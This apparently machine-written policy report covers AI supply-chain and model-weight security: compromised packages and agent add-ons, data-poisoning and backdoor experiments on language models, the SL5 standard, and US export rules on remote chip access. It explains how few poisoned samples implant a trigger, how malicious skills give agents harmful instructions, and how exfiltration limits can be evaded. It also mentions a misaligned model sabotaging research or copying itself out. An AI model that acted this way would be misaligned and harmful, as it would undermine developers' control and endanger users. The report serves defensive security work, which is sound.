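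A scanner then looks for known malware and for scripts packaged with the weights, but it will miss some. The guidance cites 2025 research in which malicious model files got past the security checks on popular sharing sites. The vendor can load a doubtful model on an isolated machine and watch for unexpected network connections or new programs. A file with no signature or history stays in quarantine until someone supplies the missing evidence or approves an exception. The gate is still only a design, with no measurements yet of how often it would delay harmless files or how much staff time it would take.

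After checking the files, the vendor tests behaviour. For the chatbot, it could use several hundred past claims with verified outcomes and also try to extract another claimant's file. These tests find ordinary errors and crude tampering. The vendor also has to protect the test set, because comparing results with corrupted answers is worthless. The eight-country guidance also suggests training several models on different data and checking where their outputs differ, though it says this may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

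It also recommends reproducible builds, in which the user builds the product from its published components and checks that the hash matches. This can work for libraries but is much less useful for trained models, because two runs of the same training produce different weights.

The vendor should keep a register of approved versions and repeat the tests before it adopts a new one. A hosted model can change between releases, so the vendor also has to rerun a fixed set of questions on a schedule. For software packages, it often helps to wait before installing a new release. The malicious LiteLLM versions of March and October were each available only briefly, so a vendor that installed only releases at least a week old would have avoided both. Security fixes would also arrive a week late, so a sensible rule would let staff install an urgent fix sooner after checking it by hand.

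### Attacks on packages, model files and add-ons

The March attack on LiteLLM was part of a longer campaign. The same group compromised the Trivy scanner on 19 March and tools from Checkmarx, another security company, on 23 March, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The malicious LiteLLM versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared the next day. Two malicious versions of telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, followed on 27 March, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Mercor, the training-data company, said it was one of thousands of firms affected, a number roughly consistent with CloudSEK's estimate.

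An SBOM for the finished chatbot would not have included Trivy, because LiteLLM's developers used the scanner while building their library and did not ship it. A buyer who wants to know about this kind of exposure has to ask suppliers which tools they use to build and test their products, as well as what those products contain.

Known malicious files on model-sharing sites are much rarer than malicious packages or add-ons. The scan described earlier found five among Hugging Face's millions of public models. The true number is probably higher, because scans miss malware they aren't built to detect, but a randomly chosen model is very unlikely to contain known malware.

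Add-ons for AI agents have a far worse record. Users of the AI agent OpenClaw can install "skills", add-ons that give it new abilities, from a community marketplace called ClawHub. The security firm Koi first found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 12%. By 16 February 2026 the count had risen to 824 and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, which put the malicious share at just under 8%, according to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026). Some of the malicious skills were disguised as security scanners. Another firm, Bitdefender, reported a share of about 17% among the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks, according to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. The two firms' figures are not directly comparable because they come from different samples.

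A malicious skill can give the agent harmful instructions in ordinary language, without exploiting a software flaw, and the agent may carry them out using its own access to files, passwords and logged-in accounts. A scanner that looks only for harmful code could miss these instructions. If the agency's chatbot ever accepts add-ons, staff should review each one as carefully as they would a request to give its author a login.

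There are few published statistics on real-world data poisoning. The eight-country guidance refers to joint reporting that confirmed hostile actors are already poisoning AI training data, but gives no number of cases. The best evidence on how much effort an attack takes comes from experiments.

### Experiments with poisoned training data

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, for instance 0.1%. That would make large models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase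 and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until it saw the trigger, then produce gibberish.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. At the old figure of 0.1%, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and the researchers considered a rise of 50 enough to show noticeable damage.

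Gibberish is more a nuisance than a danger, and frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. But Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the total when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. A backdoor may therefore fade if the developer keeps training, though a buyer has no obvious way to know whether it has.

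These results suggest that adding clean data does little to protect a model, and a more recent experiment found that it can make poisoning more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, without any clean ones, raised the rate to 4% at most.

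Clarke and colleagues think the clean data helps the model work out which feature goes with the hidden behaviour. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, and training tends to attribute the German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a simple formula:

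L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

L is the share of the hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present, p is the number of poisoned examples, and n is the number of clean ones. The value q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. That is close to the measured result, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, and the formula cannot explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works by itself.

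The effect also appeared in an image classifier and in a test of harmful behaviour. In that test, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers under a particular instruction 6.7% of the time after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 15.7% of the time after training on a mixture. The rate hardly changed under an ordinary instruction. The language experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small models, so they do not show that the effect occurs when a developer trains a frontier model from scratch.

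Even so, they undermine a common way of checking data. The chatbot vendor might buy examples from a contractor, train a small model on them and find nothing wrong, but the same examples could still do harm once mixed with the agency's letters. The vendor therefore also has to test the model that it trains on the final mixture. That test may miss the problem too, since someone who asked the German-speaking model a thousand questions without mentioning Michael would have concluded that it was fine. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing names, templates and other marks of a particular source before mixing data, but they have not tested whether this works.

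### Whether component lists improve security

The best argument for component lists is that they speed up the response to an attack. The chatbot's list includes LiteLLM 1.82.7, one of the two malicious versions released in March. Once the attack was public, an agency with lists for all its systems could have searched them for both version numbers in minutes, while an agency without them would have had to ask every vendor. CISA says SBOMs significantly improve response times but gives no figures. The lists help only after someone has discovered the attack, when a malicious package may already have stolen passwords. They also depend on the vendor issuing a new list with each release, because an old list could miss the malicious version.

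Someone also has to use the lists. The G7 group says that a list is not sufficient by itself and that organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices. Earlier studies that Dutta and Moharir cite found that practitioners value SBOMs but have trouble with tools, trust and adoption. The available tools have gaps in both producing and using lists. Radanliev and colleagues point out that different generators can produce different lists from the same software. An agency with no suitable tool may file a valid list and never use it. The requirement should therefore name the team that will check the list against new security notices, and it should set a deadline for acting on a match.

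The lists are often incomplete, too. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) reports completeness scores for lists generated with a standard tool for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average score was 54 out of 100 and the highest was 68.7. Every list had the fields the format requires, such as a serial number, but far fewer had the information a cautious buyer would look for.

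| Information | Share of lists that included it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |

Nearly all the lists had something in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. Placeholder text would satisfy a contract that requires "a valid AI bill of materials", so the agency should specify which fields need real content.

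The tool may account for some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every list, which suggests that the tool failed to extract information that some model pages probably contained. A vendor preparing a list for a paying customer could produce a more complete one. But the gaps also depend on how publishers document their models. Among models that cited a research paper and named their datasets, 49% had information on technical limitations, compared with 7% of models that did neither.

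Training data is the hardest part of the list to fill in. A developer may keep its sources secret to protect its methods or avoid copyright claims, and a detailed list could help an attacker choose a target. CISA allows authors to withhold information, but says recipients may treat a list as incomplete if essential details are missing. Without the names of the datasets, the agency receiving the list cannot tell whether the model learned from a source later found to be poisoned. It also cannot tell whether the developer trained the model on the public questions that the agency uses for testing, which would inflate the test scores.

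Fuller disclosure of training data would be of limited help against poisoning. If an attacker had slipped 250 poisoned documents into a web crawl, an entry that read "web crawl, 2025" would be accurate but would not help anyone find them. Even a reviewer with access to all the data might miss them, since the German experiment shows that harmful examples can look entirely innocent. Component lists therefore improve security most when a bad component has a name and version number that someone can look up, which is usually the case for software but rarely for training data.

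The agency has reason to limit what the chatbot can do because the pre-training row is marked "unknown". Tan and colleagues recommend giving a model only the permissions it needs, restricting its network access and keeping central logs. The chatbot could have read-only access to the claims database, see only the file of the claimant who has logged in, and pass any change to staff. A backdoor could still make the chatbot give bad advice, but the chatbot could not alter a claim or open someone else's file.

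## Protecting model weights and training clusters

Thieves can steal a developer's model weights even if none of its components are compromised. The frontier developer in the earlier example therefore also needs requirements that protect its weights and its training clusters, the large groups of linked accelerators on which it trains its models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), which the SL5 Task Force released in March as version 0.1, proposes a detailed set. The draft is aimed at the highest of RAND's security levels, but developers could use many of its controls at lower levels.

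### The form and status of the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard is a control overlay, meaning it selects controls from a general security catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53, and adapts them for one kind of system. Many of the catalogue's controls have blanks for each organisation to fill in. One control, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but doesn't specify which actions. Under the overlay, developers should concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on weights, at least one of the two people must come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form because high-security organisations already use the catalogue and an overlay shows them only what is new.

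An assessor could not certify a developer against version 0.1 alone. It draws on ten families of controls but covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specially designed chips and a vetted workforce. A developer would also need most of the ordinary controls for a high-security system. Later versions will map these from Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's standard for cloud systems that hold secret information.

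The task force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, but adoption is still some way off. Senior security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but according to the acknowledgments, being named does not imply endorsement. Thiergart's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* also lists plans for a new version of the standard, guidance on implementing it, and work with NIST on voluntary standards. A developer that waits for all of these before designing a building or negotiating with a chip maker will probably miss the target date.

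### Isolated networks and weight enclaves

The draft puts the weights behind two layers of isolation. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites if encrypted links join them. Each link needs two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are inside the outer network and hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Each enclave has to fit in a single building. Only tested and signed programs on an approved list can run there, and nobody can write and run code interactively. A researcher planning a training run would write the program in the outer network, have it tested and signed, send it into the enclave, and get back a limited amount of output. Fixing even a small bug would require testing and signing the program again.

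The outer network is less strict. Researchers can test unreviewed code there, and experiments written by a protected model can run on confined machines with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues designed this arrangement mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research and gets most of a model's value from internal work. It does not suit a public chatbot, because customers cannot reach a network with no outside connections.

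External data first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it for poisoning and other attacks and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot stop sophisticated attackers. They recommend recording which version of the detector checked each dataset, so that the developer can rescan old data when a better detector becomes available.

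Some developers already use simpler versions of these controls. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described more than 100 security controls for the company's most capable model, including two-person approval for access to weights and an approved list of programs for staff computers. Anthropic designed the controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, a much lower standard than SL5.

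### Limits on outbound data

The SL5 draft takes advantage of the large size of model weights by requiring hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave. The limit should hold even if an intruder controls the computers inside the enclave and nobody has noticed.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte. A thief would need about 12 days to copy it out at one megabyte a second, or about three years at ten kilobytes a second. The last column of the table shows the times if the thief could shrink the file to a tenth of its size.

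| Outbound limit | One terabyte | The same model at a tenth of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 116 days |

Slowing a leak of model weights gives the developer more time to notice it. If the security team has a 5% chance of detecting the leak on any given day, it has about a 46% chance of detecting it within 12 days and a more than 99% chance within 116 days. If the leak takes three years, the model may also no longer be worth having by the time the thief gets all of it.

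Compression can greatly weaken this protection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) found that attackers could compress weights far more than developers normally do, cutting the transfer time from months to days. The developer should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief, with a margin for future improvements in compression.

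If a limit on outbound data applies to each connection, an attacker can get around it by splitting the file across many connections. At ten kilobytes a second per connection, an attacker using 10,000 connections could remove a terabyte in under three hours. The limit therefore has to apply to all data leaving the enclave. The developer should also keep a running total across all its enclaves, because an attacker could take a different part of the model from each.

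A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building, since a terabyte fits on a drive smaller than a phone. The SL5 draft adds to this risk by requiring developers to use encrypted drives for any transfer between enclaves that exceeds the limit. A stolen drive is useless without its key, so no one person should be able to get both.

The draft gives no figure for the limit, which depends on the size of the model and how much data has to leave for legitimate reasons. Ten kilobytes a second, or about three pages of plain text a second, would be enough to send roughly 29,000 people ten pages each per day. That might be enough for a developer's own staff, but a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

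Compression can also reduce legitimate traffic, allowing the developer to set a lower limit on outgoing data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model shorten its answers and then compressed them, reducing them to 3% to 4% of their original size. At that rate, ten kilobytes a second could serve about 800,000 people. In a more extreme method, a small model asked a large one ten yes-or-no questions and used the replies to improve its own answer, so the large model sent only ten bits. This recovered 23% to 72% of the difference in ability between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. However, some of the gain came from the extra thinking, and on a few tests the small model did at least as well by answering its own questions.

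An intruder might also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to fake customers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose that a separate server rerun the model with the same random seed and flag any words the model was unlikely to have produced. They estimate that this would slow an undetected leak at least 100-fold. They tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are much smaller than frontier models.

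It is still unclear how well outbound limits would work at a large developer. Redwood Research's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gave a 25% chance that the limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and a 60% chance that the limits would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. These are the guesses of one person who disclaims expertise in security. Anthropic had preliminary limits in place by May 2025 and expected to lower them over time until undetected theft became very difficult. It also found that setting the limits forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

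### Staff and buildings

An employee with authorised access can get past many of these barriers, so the SL5 draft sorts every job into five tiers by how close it is to the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two tiers, the company also interviews the employee and people who know them. Obligations increase with each tier. Staff in the third tier have to report foreign contacts, those in the fourth have to give notice of travel, and those in the fifth, who have custody of the weights, accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company repeats its checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

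Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting is inherently limited because companies can lawfully consult only certain sources. They leave open whether SL5 is possible without government help, such as shared intelligence or a new legal power. They are also unsure how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws would permit. The controls therefore allow for vetting that sometimes fails. Even top-tier staff must work in pairs in the most sensitive areas, and they must escort everyone else.

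*AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), says that AI agents can be insiders because they act on their own inside the systems they work on. A misaligned model might sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside systems. Many of the controls against spies would also help against such a model, but version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard has no controls specifically for this threat.

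For buildings, the draft adapts ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier, and windows are banned unless a safety code requires them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which makes it hard to follow someone in. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned inside. If sensitive material is kept outside locked containers, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes.

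Computers also give off faint radio signals, from which a state agency may be able to extract information. The draft requires machines that process protected models to be kept in shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that developers need the full 100 decibels.

In government, an outside official approves such a facility before anyone uses it. Under the SL5 draft, the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would approve it, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this gives. A buyer that relies on the standard should ask for an outside assessment of the facility.

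### Chips and firmware

The chips may take the longest to prepare. SL5 requires an accelerator that protects the weights even from the server it is plugged into. It must reject any firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, and prove its identity and settings before it receives sensitive data. The weights arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator can decrypt them. While it works, the accelerator blocks the server from the relevant memory, and it encrypts the results before the server can access them.

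Current chips meet only some of these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks on the chip. Attackers might also combine several approved operations to leak data that no single operation would leak. A developer has to raise these requirements while the manufacturer is still designing the chip, because the necessary hardware cannot be added later.

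When the chips arrive, the developer tests a sample to confirm that the security features work. It also physically inspects critical parts, for example with X-rays. Sampling works reasonably well for checking a design, but it is unlikely to catch a few sabotaged chips. If someone had altered 5 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them about 5% of the time. Developers can reduce this risk by vetting suppliers and tracking shipments. The draft mostly refers them to SP 800-161 for these measures.

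Chips that pass inspection can still become unsafe when someone updates their firmware. Guo and Tomlinson consider firmware one of the most significant threats to AI data centres. Malicious firmware runs below the operating system, where many security tools cannot detect it, and it can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk, so an operator that finds an intruder and wipes every server may still not remove the intruder.

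### Where common standards fail in training clusters

A developer could instead follow the security standards that ordinary data centres use. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared several of these standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found much of their content still useful, but concluded that none of them was designed for AI training.

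The clearest mismatch between common security standards and training clusters is in network traffic. The standards concentrate on data entering and leaving a data centre, where firewalls can inspect it. In a training cluster, most data moves between accelerators inside the building, too fast for ordinary tools to inspect and over networks that have no inspection points. An intruder who gets inside may meet few further checks. The SL5 draft addresses part of this problem by calling for encryption of the traffic between accelerators, which protects the data even if nobody can inspect it.

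The management network is another weak point. Each server has a small separate computer, called a baseboard management controller, that lets administrators restart the server, change its settings and update its firmware remotely. This controller runs independently of the server's operating system, so the operating system's protections do not cover it. An attacker who takes over the management network could spread across the whole cluster.

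| Weak point | Why common standards fall short | The foundation's interim advice |
|---|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Accelerator networks have no inspection points | Start from the SP 800-53 high-impact controls and record where accelerator networks need substitutes |
| Management network | One compromise can spread through a cluster | Isolate it, restrict access, and protect it as the most sensitive network |
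| Firmware | There are many more devices to trust, from few suppliers | Vet firmware providers and set rules for updates |
| Checkpoints | Standards do not adequately cover their integrity or who can access them | Treat their storage as a highly privileged system |
| Detection and response | Monitoring tools may not keep up, and stopping a cluster wastes expensive computing time | Define AI-specific incidents and write a response plan for each |

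Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. They need these copies because hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. But checkpoints are portable, and a long training run can produce many of them. A developer that guards only the finished weights leaves nearly complete copies of the model with weaker protection.

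If a developer discovers that someone altered a checkpoint three weeks ago and that training has continued from it, going back to an earlier copy would waste three weeks of computing, but carrying on might build a backdoor into the final model. The response plan should specify who can stop a run and how long to keep old checkpoints. For suspected theft, it should let security staff cut the outbound connection immediately, without the research team's agreement.

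The foundation's analysis does not cover clusters that several customers share. Guo and Tomlinson warn that one customer of a shared cluster may be able to read data another has left in an accelerator's memory if the operator does not clear it properly. A developer that rents its cluster should require the operator to clear the memory between customers, or pay for machines that nobody else uses.

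### NIST's overlays and profile

NIST is working on official versions of much of this guidance, including its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed that project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* to follow an executive order of 29 September, which told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". Documents from before the change keep their old titles, so readers need to search for both names.

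COSIS's voluntary overlays will adapt SP 800-53 for five uses: generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of developers. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project page had only a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. That outline is written for systems where a security failure would do moderate harm, so the foundation's advice to start from the high-impact controls is much better suited to frontier weights. The overlay for developers would be the most relevant, but NIST has not yet published a draft of it.

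A second project applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, to AI. The preliminary draft, NIST IR 8596, is called the Cyber AI Profile, but the project page now uses the name *Cyber SI Profile*. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held working sessions in April and May. The project page still lists NIST as reviewing comments. The profile will help an organisation set priorities, but a contract that needs specific controls should cite SP 800-53.

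Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, is the closest of the three to a standard for training clusters, which IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* had called for NIST to develop. According to the draft, no established standards currently exist specifically for AI data centres. It covers only the computing systems, leaving buildings, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a related project. Its suggestions include limiting the rate at which data enters and leaves some high-security sites. Comments closed on 25 September. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, had advised companies to use the comment period to press for flexibility, since the document will help shape what others expect of them. Flexibility would help companies with unusual hardware, but could leave an assessor with little to check.

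### Research speed and the losses prevented

The main argument against strict security is that it slows research. Under the SL5 draft, researchers would wait for signed code, and developers might have to stop training one model across several sites. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft has linked distant data centres to train a model together in near real time. Weight enclaves in different buildings could not do this, because the draft bans direct network links between them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some training might work with a daily exchange of encrypted drives, but they call the idea speculative. Safety research would suffer too, because people who study a model's internal workings need direct access to its weights.

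According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, companies could already use proven technology to build highly secure data centers for running trained models. But limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make these sites unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

The argument for strict security is that a theft can erase far more of a developer's lead than the security would. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals, and a theft would wipe out that lead. If strict security slowed its research by 10%, the developer would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. Security would make up for that loss if it cut the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, because 20% of six months is also 1.2 months. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has published good estimates of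 either the slowdown or the chance of theft.

The calculation also leaves out harm to third parties, which developers have less incentive to prevent. This is the best reason for a government or large customer to set a minimum security standard.

Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them, so that it could test and improve them early. It tried to limit the cost by restricting which attackers it would defend against. Its policy covers criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and ordinary insiders, but excludes sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that the company falls short even of this standard. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

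Much of the slowdown in research comes from using SL5 controls, while preparing for them mainly costs money. A developer can put up a suitable building, negotiate with chip makers and start vetting staff while its researchers carry on much as before. Day to day, researchers would also see little delay from some controls, such as isolating the management network, guarding checkpoints and measuring outbound data. Policymakers could require these now and reserve the ban on interactive code and the single-building rule for models whose theft would do the most harm.

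## Keeping chips and rented computing power from barred users

The US requires companies that sell advanced chips, or rent out time on them, to check their customers and turn some away. It relies on these companies to help keep the chips from users barred by export rules, because no government can inspect every shipment or watch every data centre.

The US restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the restriction to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). Chinese companies could still rent access to the chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* notes that iFlyTek rented access to Nvidia's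 A100 chips through cloud providers and other third parties. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and companies there built data centres to serve customers in China.

BIS has closed much of this gap with a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors". It took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so companies have to comply immediately, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the text.

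### Who needs a licence

The rule covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who exports these items, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know the items are going to a data centre that gives barred companies more than a set amount of computing power. The data centre can be in any foreign country. A company is barred if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or one of about two dozen countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

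The seller has to get the licence before shipping, but the data centre's operator may also need one later. If an operator installs chips for local banks and a year later rents them to a barred company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, for which the operator needs a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for foreign data centres that US companies run. A seller that ships without a licence has to warn the buyer about this requirement.

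An operator needs to check whom a customer serves as well as the customer's nationality. The rule also covers a customer from an allowed country that trains models for a barred company or provides models to one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Read literally, this could include a French AI firm that rents a large cluster and has one Chinese retailer among its clients. BIS may not intend that, but a cautious operator would ask the firm to state in writing whether it has such clients.

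The rule's text does not cover data centres inside the US, because the chips in them have not been exported. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* concludes that it also does not cover computing power rented from them. Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* expect the big American cloud companies to refuse to rent to Chinese competitors anyway. That would be a commercial choice, and a smaller provider that needs customers might choose differently.

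### Counting the computing power

The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP". TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export rules:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (length of each number, in bits)

An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all chips that barred companies can use. The table gives estimates from *BIS Buys a New Toaster* of how many chips it takes to exceed the threshold.

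| Nvidia hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB300 rack of 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Because the threshold is fixed, each new generation will need fewer chips to cross it. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, says it is already low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Unless BIS raises it, a rule aimed at large training runs will also cover fairly small rentals.

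An operator cannot stay below the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. The count covers "linked data centers", meaning separate sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single unit. A digital connection is enough to link them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves barred companies from the rest.

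It is less clear whether each barred customer has its own allowance or all of them share one. The text refers to access for "companies", in the plural, and WilmerHale describes a combined total, but Katten advises tracking the amount for each customer group. If they share one, four unrelated Chinese start-ups each renting 200 H100s from the same data centre would together exceed it. An operator that wants to be safe should track both the combined total and the total for each customer group.

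An older test has no minimum size. BIS says its 2023 rule already required a licence when a barred company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the total computing power. A barred company renting 400 of a data centre's 600 H100s would have only 6.3 million TPP, well below the new threshold. But it would be using two-thirds of the site's computing power, so on BIS's reading the seller would have needed a licence for those chips.

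### Checking customers and their owners

Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A seller could once have reduced its risk by asking few questions, but the new rule makes this much harder.

The seller now has to obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks have to establish whether barred persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller then has to resolve the doubt before shipping, get a licence, or give up the sale.

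Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rule as requiring sellers to look beyond the definition of a barred company and consider control as well as ownership. For example, a company might move its legal headquarters to Singapore while the same people in Beijing continue to run it. BIS wants the checks to catch restructurings like this, but it has not said how much influence counts as control.

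Katten recommends that data centres screen customers' beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own them), ask what each customer will use the chips for, and write contracts that ban resale to barred companies and let the operator audit customers and cut them off. These measures are sensible, but they depend on the operator wanting truthful answers. An operator with empty racks and a large loan has a motive to accept weak answers, and the company that sold it the chips sees only the paperwork.

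Views differ on how hard compliance will be. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, thinks it can be as simple as collecting basic customer information. Holland & Knight expects a significant new burden. Both may be right about different customers. An operator can easily identify a hospital or a bank, but finding out who ultimately uses the capacity a reseller has bought could take weeks, and the operator may have to repeat the work whenever the reseller signs a new client.

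### Added destinations, deadlines and exemptions

Sellers now also need a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. This brings the number of destinations that require a licence to about 45, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

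The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US. Instead, the seller must send BIS a report by the first business day of the month after each transaction. Each report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, any further end users, the product, its TPP and the quantity (National Law Review, 2026). Under a separate arrangement, most shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence that BIS will presumptively approve, but companies on an approved list need none.

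Data centres already serving barred companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". An application still pending at BIS on that date may not be enough. According to Legal 500, it is unclear what happens to data centres that apply unsuccessfully and which factors BIS will consider in its case-by-case reviews. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

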